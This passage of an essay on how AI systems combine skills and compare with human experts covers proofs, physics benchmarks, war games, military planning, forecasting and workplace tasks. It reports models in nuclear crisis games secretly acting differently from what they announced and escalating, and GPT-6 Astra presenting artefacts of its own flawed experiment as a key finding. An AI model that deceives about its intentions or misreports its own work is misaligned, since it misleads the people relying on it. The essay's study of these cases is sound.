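GPT-4 did reasonably well when asked to combine five skills, while most of the other models tested in 2023 struggled with more than two or three. With so many possible requests, GPT-4 could hardly have seen an example of each one, so it must have been combining skills in new ways.

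The number of skill sets in the table grows faster than linearly with the number of skills, but not exponentially. For sets of five, doubling the list from 101 skills to 202 would multiply the number of sets by about 34. The table also counts possible requests rather than useful results, so it doesn't measure the returns to breadth. A short paragraph about gardening that contains a metaphor and a self-serving bias is a good test of flexibility, but there is no practical need for 79 million such paragraphs.

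Models can also learn to combine skills better. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues trained two smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills. The models got better at combining four or five, even with skills that were not in the training texts.

A later experiment taught a model individual skills separately from the skill of combining them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught the model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one operation to the result of another. The model could then handle longer chains than it had practised. It could also combine operations in a different kind of puzzle, as long as it already knew that puzzle's basic operations. Supervised training on the same problems produced neither result.

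People who had just read the fortress story often failed to apply it to the tumour without a hint, but models can apparently practise combining two pieces of knowledge and then do it elsewhere. This supports an advantage from breadth better than the correlations do, because a general ability to combine knowledge would become more useful with every skill a model gains. However, the operations were artificial and each fitted neatly into the next, whereas a statistician and a chemist usually have to work out what they need from each other.

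### Why smooth progress can look like a sudden jump

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained a small image generator on pictures of simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size, but left out some combinations. The generator might see a large red circle, a large blue circle and a large red triangle, but never a large blue triangle. It gradually learned to control each feature, then rather suddenly became able to draw the missing combinations. The researchers think this happened because a picture is right only if every feature is right, so the success rate for whole pictures depends on the product of the success rates for each feature.

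If a model succeeds at each skill independently and has no trouble combining them, the effect looks like this:

| Success rate on each skill | Task needing three skills | Task needing ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 34% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

If every skill starts at 50% and improves by ten percentage points a year, the model will still fail the ten-skill task about 97% of the time after two years. Someone who tests only that task will see almost no progress. Three years later, the model will succeed every time, even though each skill improved at a constant rate and none helped another. In practice, improvement often slows as a skill approaches 100%, which would make the last part of the rise less steep.

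Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps in ability come from how the models are scored. If a test gives no marks unless every digit of a long sum is right, a model that steadily gets more digits right will seem to learn addition suddenly. With partial credit, the improvement looks smooth.

That is a good reason not to treat a jump as evidence of a new kind of intelligence or of exponential growth. But the jump can still matter. If a vaccine requires ten steps, completing only nine may be useless, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right way to measure the outcome. Testing the skills separately would give earlier warning that success was getting close.

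The product is also a useful baseline for measuring how well a model combines skills. If a model succeeds at three skills 90% of the time each, it should succeed at a task that needs all three about 73% of the time. If it succeeds only 50% of the time, either it performs worse when it combines the skills or the skills are harder to use in that setting. If it does better than 73%, its successes may tend to coincide, or one skill may be making up for errors in another. Benchmarks that report only a total score can't distinguish these cases.

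### Choosing the right skill

A system with many skills also has to decide which one to use. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) gave a model a task and a written list of skills, each with a name and a short description, and had it pick the right one. The model picked correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills on the list, but only about 20% of the time with 200.

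If every skill were needed equally often, a list of 20 would give a model the effective use of about 18 skills, and a list of 200 would give it about 40. Ten times as many skills would only slightly more than double what the model could do. The curve Li fitted to the results is even less favourable to long lists, implying that the effective number peaks at roughly 45, when the list has a little over 100 skills, and then declines.

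Similar skills caused most of the errors. The models always chose correctly among 20 clearly different skills. Adding one similar skill for each, such as "compute the average" beside "calculate the sum", lowered accuracy by 7 to 30%, and adding two lowered it by 17 to 63%. Longer instructions for each skill made little difference to accuracy. On long lists, having the model choose a group of skills first and then a skill within it restored much of the accuracy.

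The experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old, and newer models may cope with much longer lists. Choosing from a written list may also be quite different from using skills learned in training. But the difficulty is general, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of skills. A model could combine the skills in any pair, but it could also confuse them if they are alike.

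## How well do AI systems do in science, military planning and economics?

Tests of separate skills show little about how a system compares with the people who practise a profession. That comparison requires giving the system some of the profession's own work, and the result depends on which people it is compared with. A system can beat an average professional but lose to the best one, or beat the best one at a given task but still fall short of the whole field, whose members have had thousands of attempts between them.

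### Mathematics

In mathematics, the comparison is with a whole field. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and the company's model Claude had found together. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups of Lean specialists had confirmed it by the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

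Claude and Levent Alpöge outdid everyone else on one problem by proving the Riemann Hypothesis, which had gone unproved for 167 years. It was a joint effort. In his announcement, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes steering the work towards combining two quite different ideas that were already present in a simplified setting. Claude then far outpaced him. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that some of Claude's advances went beyond his command of the mathematics. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, was working on a different proof without AI, and his 940-page manuscript still has gaps.

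According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford described something similar in OpenAI's earlier proof, from October, of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. He said it used a lot of things that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. This is a good example of integration, because the pieces existed and nobody had joined them. However, it is one mathematician's reading of one proof, and all the pieces came from mathematics.

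The quasi-Riemann proof was part of a very large release on 6 October, which also contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed, is about long lists of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknown numbers in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around. According to the conjecture, even when some choice of the numbers satisfies 99% of the equations, finding a choice that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that no fast method exists unless a great many other hard problems have one too. It follows that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations.

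Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, writes on his blog that she spent weeks working through the proof with Khot and other colleagues. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that she found a completely new construction at the centre of the proof and thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

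OpenAI tried the model on about 4,000 open problems. The solutions fall into 372 families, so it solved roughly one problem in eleven. Most solutions came from a single prompt, and they took an average of three hours' computing each. By one ranking, the solved problems include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026).

The system answered one in eleven of the questions, all of which the whole profession had failed to answer. In the terms of the two-expert model, it solved problems that lay outside the pool of everyone who had tried. Still, a list of open problems leaves out everything that mathematicians have already solved, so it can't show how much of their past work a model could have done by itself. Mathematicians also invent the conjectures. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points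 out that people develop their feeling for good new questions while struggling with old ones, so it's unclear where new questions would come from if AI solved the old ones.

### Theoretical physics

A more systematic test in physics compares AI systems with the leading specialist on each problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from experts in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and people in neighbouring specialities much longer. The answers are numbers that nobody could guess. The researchers ran each AI agent (a model with tools such as a programming environment) once with web search and once without.

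| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without | Cost per problem with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at list price |

One problem starts from a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, rework its equations for four dimensions, and solve them numerically, handling the points where they diverge. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern agents, only a few people knew both the physics and the numerical technique, and that they would have needed several days. The problem is therefore a small example of a task that requires two specialised skills at once.

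This is about as strong as evidence of coverage gets, because no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. The researchers first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, but on checking they found that the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors and that Astra was right.

However, the experts didn't take the test under the same conditions. They supplied problems they could solve, often by changing a few parameters in their own recent papers, and some of them used AI. With 50 problems and one run, Astra's score is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89%, so the difference between 46 and 49 may well be luck.

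The five agents also show how little pooling can add. Astra solved every problem that any of the others solved, so a pool of all five would have scored 49, the same as Astra alone. None of them solved the one remaining problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. This required working backwards from the data and reading the question a little loosely.

Despite this skill, no agent working alone has yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, found a good question about it and turned that question into a calculation. A good physicist who finds a problem too hard will swap it for an easier one that is just as interesting. In the researchers' experience, agents are bad at this, and when asked for new problems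 they dwell on details that people find dull. Shockley's account of scientific output as a product of steps fits this case well. But the judgement about agents' taste in problems rests on conversations and impressions, and the researchers say they can't quantify it.

### Laboratory science

Outside mathematics and theory, scientific work usually requires experiments. In February 2025 Google tested its "AI co-scientist" on a question that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years answering, about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days the system ranked their unpublished answer first among its hypotheses. New Scientist later pointed out that an earlier paper by the same team had contained an important part of the answer. The test compared the system with only one expert group, and only on forming the hypothesis. The group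 knew the answer was right because it had done the experiments, without which the system's hypotheses would have been untested.

Automating experiments makes them faster, but people still have to agree on what was found, and the speed is worth much less if the products are misidentified. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that an AI-guided robotic laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. A group of chemists that included Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Many of the products were probably known compounds that the software had misidentified.

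### Language models in war games

No tool can verify a military plan the way Lean verifies a mathematical proof. Researchers have mostly studied how language models act in simulated crises. The best-known comparison with human experts is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the US and China, and OpenAI models of the time faced the same decisions. The experts and the models broadly agreed but differed on many individual actions.

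*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the experiment as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people. But the original wording, quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), is that they "can be more aggressive", depending on the scenario. The models' responses also barely changed when they were told that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. These models are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

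In Payne's own study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, each against another model or a copy of itself. On each turn both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

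The play was sophisticated in some ways. Claude, for example, did what it had announced when the stakes were low, then regularly went further once nuclear weapons were involved. The models also used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in most of their games: Claude in 86%, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing badly.

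The study is better evidence that the models are dangerous strategists than that they are skilled ones. No people played, so there is no human score to compare with. The models' ranking also depended heavily on the rules. Without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games against the other two models, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games. With a deadline, Claude's win rate fell to 33% and GPT-5.2's rose to 75%. Testing only games without a deadline might have made GPT-5.2 seem too timid to be dangerous.

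The rules also shape what counts as good play. Every game ended with a winner, so a player who gave up some territory and avoided a nuclear war would have lost, though a real leader who did the same may have done very well.

The models often failed to use warnings they had identified, which is a shortcoming by any standard. Shortly before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating strike, Gemini identified the possibility that its opponent's repeated false alarms were hiding preparations for such an attack, but still forecast something milder. People who had read the fortress story similarly had trouble applying it to the tumour problem.

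*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with people, though not experts. Groups of students on American MBA programmes had played four crisis simulations, about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. The researchers gave the models the same briefings and the same menus of three to six actions. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% of the time in the second, after the crises had developed.

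With three to six options, picking at random would match the students' choices between 17% and 33% of the time, so by the second round the models agreed with the students about as often as chance would predict. Solopova and colleagues caution that agreement doesn't measure quality, and there is no particular reason to assume the students made the right choices on Greenland. The models justified their choices in cooperative language, emphasising stability and coordination, whereas Payne's models, given a different game, used nuclear weapons in most of their matches. A model's behaviour in a crisis seems to depend heavily on how the crisis is described to it.

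### Planning staffs against software

The armed forces have run more practical trials, in which software and officers both draw up "courses of action", which are plans for a single task, such as which aircraft should attack a target, by which route and with what support. In the second of a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, in 2025, an algorithm produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while a human team took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. That is 75 plans a minute against about one every five minutes, the 400-fold advantage in speed that Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

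The general who gave the figures added that not all of the plans would have worked. The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both can be true, because people make unworkable plans too. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output, so after a certain point more options are useful only if there is a reliable way to sort them.

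The third experiment, in September 2025, was a closer test of the plans' quality. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans to be viable and tactically valid, against 48% of those from military personnel. The personnel took around 19 minutes, and the software was up to 90% faster, which would bring the time down to about two minutes. That is a much smaller speedup than 400-fold, but the improvement in quality matters more.

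The people in the comparison worked under unusual conditions. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) describes staff trained mainly in air operations who had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The staff had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Meanwhile, the company behind the winning tool had converted all the data into a form its software could use. The 97% is also the best score among several tools, and picking the best tends to inflate the figure.

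The tool beat ordinary professionals working outside their usual jobs, which is a real achievement but far from matching the best military strategists. The people struggled because the problems crossed several fields at once, whereas the software could still use the missile tables while working on the jammers. Having all this knowledge in one system gave it a modest advantage, at one of the 13 stages the Air Force counts in producing a plan that people can carry out.

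The US military has also used software in real operations for some time. Its Maven Smart System, built by Palantir and others, combines satellite images, sensor data and reports to help staff choose targets. Emelia Probasco, in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), found that an army unit using Maven in exercises could handle targets with about 20 people as efficiently as a cell of some 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But Maven was less accurate than the unit's soldiers at identifying tanks in images at the time. Bloomberg reported the same year that the soldiers could do so correctly 84% of the time, compared with around 60% for Maven.

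Maven's performance in the 2026 war with Iran is disputed. A strike could go wrong because of the software, old intelligence, or an officer who had too little time to check. To identify the cause, an investigator would need to know what the system proposed, what the staff changed, and what they would have done without the system. Armed forces seldom publish any of that.

### Why strategy is so hard to score

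An evaluator can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel for the route of a proposed raid, but it is much harder to judge whether the raid was a good idea. Wars are rare, and nobody can see how one would have gone under another plan. A bad plan can succeed because the enemy blunders. People also disagree, sometimes for decades, about what counted as winning.

If a strategist would win 60% of evenly matched wars, it would take a record of about 200 such wars to show, by the usual statistical standards, that the strategist does better than chance. No general has such a record, so it isn't clear who "the best strategist" is that an AI should be compared with. Historians can also study a general's reasoning, which can be good or bad whatever the result, but their verdict depends on who is judging.

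### Economics

Economics falls in between, because part of the work produces numbers that can be checked later. Language models may also do better on such questions. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), models answered questions about the 2026 Middle East conflict using only the information available at each moment. They were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones with many actors.

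The best-known ongoing contest between AI and skilled human forecasters is ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions cover economic statistics, share prices, politics and conflict. Forecasters give probabilities, and the contest uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

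In October 2025 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. Models had by then overtaken the general public. Extrapolating the trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. That trend was measured on models several generations older than GPT-6 Astra. The superforecasters' score is also an unusually demanding benchmark, because it combines the forecasts of many excellent individuals.

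Comparisons with professional economists look better for AI, but some are seriously flawed because the model's training data may have contained the answers. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2024), asked a Google model to forecast American inflation as if from various dates between 2019 and 2023. Its errors were smaller than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years, but its training data may have covered the inflation of 2021. Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu showed in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) that a later model could recall many past economic figures exactly, and that telling it not to use them didn't reliably work. The score alone can't show whether a good "forecast" of the past reflects skill or memory, so avoiding this problem requires forecasts of events that haven't happened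 yet.

Economic research has fewer clear tests. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and asked them to reproduce the results of published social science papers and look for mistakes. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some let it lead with as little guidance as possible. Teams with an AI assistant reproduced about as many results as those without AI, while the AI-led teams did much worse. The teams without AI also found more major errors than either of the other groups. These were ordinary researchers in the field, and they used a version of ChatGPT that would now seem primitive. Agents that can solve physics research problems by adapting published code would surely be better at rerunning an economist's code. It is less obvious that they would also be better at noticing when the analysis makes no sense.

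Evidence on policy advice is thinner still. A good adviser has to predict how people will react to a measure, and one result on this is encouraging. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, which measured how different messages or descriptions changed people's answers. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters, and remained accurate for studies that had not yet been published. But survey answers are easier to predict than how millions of people will respond to a tax.

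In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng and colleagues had an AI system design taxes for a small simulated world where artificial workers gathered materials and built houses. Its tax schedules balanced equality and productivity better than standard formulas did. The workers learned by trial and error and adapted to each schedule, but the researchers had written the rules of the world, and nobody has tried the taxes in a real country. No study compares a government that follows AI advice with a similar one that follows its economists, so there is little evidence for or against the claim that AI could match all economists as advisers.

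### Feedback and the pace of progress

The fields differ a lot in how soon anyone finds out whether an answer is right.

| Kind of work | What settles whether it is right | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof-checking program | About a day for 17 million lines |
| Physics calculation | An expert's own calculation | About a day of the expert's time |
| Laboratory hypothesis | An experiment, and agreement on what it showed | Weeks to years |
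| Tactical plan | Evaluators, using known ranges, fuel and timing | Probably hours |
| Inflation forecast | Official statistics | Months to a year or more |
| Economic policy or military strategy | Historians and economists, who may disagree | Years, sometimes for ever |

Progress has been fastest at the top of the table, plausibly because reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise successful attempts. A proof checker can test millions of attempts without human involvement, whereas an economy produces one inflation figure a month. After training, a system can also make many attempts and keep only those that pass the checker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", in which he includes improving AI itself.

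Even in mathematics the feedback is not perfect. OpenAI withdrew a result related to the Hodge conjecture because of a sign error; the result had no Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge examined OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, and found that the Lean code proves the result by a different route from the accompanying paper. The checker had certified the code, but nobody had checked that it matched the paper.

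The pattern may also have causes other than feedback. AI companies have put enormous effort into mathematics and code, and mathematicians write down their reasoning more completely than generals do. The mathematical results are also from the autumn of 2026, while most of the economic ones are from 2024 and 2025, so some of the gap between the fields comes from comparing newer models with older ones.

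Physics avoids part of this problem because the same recent systems show the contrast within one field. They are excellent at calculations with a definite answer and, as far as physicists can tell, poor at choosing what to calculate. Military planning has a similar split between tactical plans, which evaluators can check, and strategic judgement, which they mostly can't. Both cases fit the idea that AI improves fastest where success is easy to recognise, although evaluators are also more likely to notice success there.

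Where real-world feedback is slow, an AI system could learn from simulations, since a computer can run a thousand simulated wars or economies overnight. But the system would learn whatever the simulation rewards. Training a model to win Payne's nuclear game, for example, would not reward it for finding the concession that might save everyone in a real crisis.

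## How well do AI systems do when one task needs several kinds of expertise?

A physics project involves choosing the question, doing the calculation and seeing what matters in the answer. The agents in the physics test were reliably good only at the calculation. Most paid work also mixes several skills. To check whether a system does as well on such work as we would predict from its separate skills, we need its results on both the whole task and each skill. Many recent tests measure performance on whole tasks, but few also measure the separate skills.

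### One research group's own work

Epoch AI's staff plan experiments, analyse data, draw charts and write short articles. In October 2026 they gave six models 11 tasks of this kind and marked the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

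*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covered six newer models. None met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

A model that scores 65% may have met the easy requirements and missed the important ones, so the score doesn't mean it did two-thirds of the job. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text to work with that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking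 out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which must make it harder for them to improve that output.

The models failed every task partly because of how Epoch AI chooses its tasks. It had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If examiners remove each task that models master, the models will keep failing the rest.

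Despite the 17-point gap between them on these tasks, the two leading models are level on Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2's score as 174, a record at the time, and Zvi, in *AI #195*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra matches it. So the general score was a poor guide to how the models would compare on real work. Fable may combine its skills better, or it may have better judgement, which most benchmarks hardly test. The number of tasks is also small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

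Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, calls it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), by which he means as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But he too finds that many tasks contain areas where it falls well behind people, and that these gaps are harder to describe than the simple errors of older models.

### Whole projects in other occupations

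OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, was an early attempt to test AI models on paid work from 44 occupations. Professionals compared a model's work with the work of a person in the same occupation, without knowing which was which. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 48% of the comparisons, and by December OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2.

Those figures suggest that models had roughly caught up with professionals, but each prompt contained every detail the model needed, and finding those details is a large part of most jobs. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the research firm SemiAnalysis makes this criticism and adds that the human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. SemiAnalysis's own test, GDPx, released in November 2026, gives models up to eight hours per task in a simulated workplace. In one finance task, about a fund buying most of a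 snack company, the facts are scattered over about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12% of the work across eleven fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology, security and alignment, so the test somewhat understates what those models could do without the filters.

Another test, AA-Briefcase, has models carry out projects that would last several weeks, using emails, Slack threads, meeting transcripts and data exports. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the individual requirements than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks. A model can meet most requirements and still complete few tasks. If a task had 20 requirements and a model met each one 84% of the time, independently, it would meet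 all 20 about 3% of the time.

Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements and had the information, but they missed details that emerge only when several sources are combined.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. They took professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. At launch in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Fable 5, which is already several versions old. Some of the increase may come from better software that the testers built around the newer models.

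Progress on whole projects is fast, but low scores don't show that models combine skills badly. An agent could fail to design a house because it is bad at technical drawing, because the job is long, or because it can't fit the drawing to the budget. Only the last is a failure to combine skills.

### A simulated shop and a game of Diplomacy

Running a vending machine takes several skills, none of them difficult. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave each model $500 and a simulated machine. The model had to email suppliers, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, against $844 for the one person who tried, but its worst run ended with less than the initial $500. Models misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and some never recovered. Later models did much better. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro finished a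 simulated year in a second version of the test with about $5,500, though Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so success seems to require both persuasion and planning. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, played 40 online games against people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

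Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues investigated the source of that success in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) by running two dozen more games. Cicero consistently outplayed people but was poor at persuading and deceiving them, and it won mainly by planning. A task that seems to need two skills may therefore need only one of them at a high enough level, so a high score doesn't prove that a system has combined the two.

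### Twenty steps at 95%

When any failed step ruins a project, the success rates of the steps multiply, as those of separate skills do. A model that gets each of twenty independent steps right 95% of the time completes 36% of its projects. At 99% per step it completes 82%, and at 99.9% it completes 98%. Someone who tested the steps one at a time might therefore underestimate how much an improvement from 95% to 99% matters.

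Raising a model's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% cuts its failure rate to a fifth, so it can complete about five times as many steps before it fails. It has an even chance of getting through 13 or 14 steps at 95%, and 69 steps at 99%.

Small gains at each step may be part of the reason models improved so suddenly at *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which a player picks cards and routes and fights through about 50 floors. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. If the floors were independent, raising a player's chance of surviving each one from 95.5% to 99.8% would raise their chance of winning a run from about 10% to about 90%. The floors aren't independent, though, because injuries and cards carry over.

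The success rates of the steps in a task multiply whether or not the steps need different kinds of expertise. If each step is equally reliable, a project with twenty steps of bookkeeping is as likely to fail as one with twenty steps spread across bookkeeping, law and negotiation. To test whether combining fields itself causes failures, an experimenter would have to compare a mixed project with an equally long one in a single field.

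### Does failure come at a constant rate?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR published its latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

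The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for such curves in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

Here *S* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *T* is the time horizon. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour ones. Under this rule, a model with a horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

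Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's early data fairly well. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing a 59-minute task and an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute one. With a constant failure rate, the task length for 80% success would be 19 minutes. People's success fell more slowly with task length than a constant rate predicts, and Ord thought this might be because they are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

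Newer figures from inside OpenAI fit the rule badly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task should square the success rate, so agents should have succeeded at only 21% of the longer tasks. In March they succeeded at 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, for which the rule predicts 5%.

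The agents may have been correcting their mistakes, but a mixture of tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose the agents succeed at 83% of one half of the shorter tasks and 9% of the other half, for an average of 46%. If every task were twice as long, the success rates would fall to 69% and 1%, for an average of 35%. The failure rate would be constant for each kind of task, but it wouldn't appear constant when the two kinds were combined.

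A mixture would also explain why the agents fail so often at short tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. If the failure rate were constant and matched the 46%, they would reach 80% success on tasks of about 50 minutes.

Naam mainly objects to using METR's chart to predict what AI will do at work. He reckons estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. Part of that gap reflects how people measure time, because METR's human testers are generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam also compares the companies' data with an extrapolation from models' general scores rather than a direct measurement of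 the same models. Still, a factor of ten wouldn't account for a gap of 33 or 41, and he is surely right that real tasks are messier than those a computer can mark.

METR has been adding less tidy tasks of its own. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A longer time horizon for coding wouldn't reveal weaknesses like these, but they matter in a project that needs judgement as well as coding.

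### Catching mistakes

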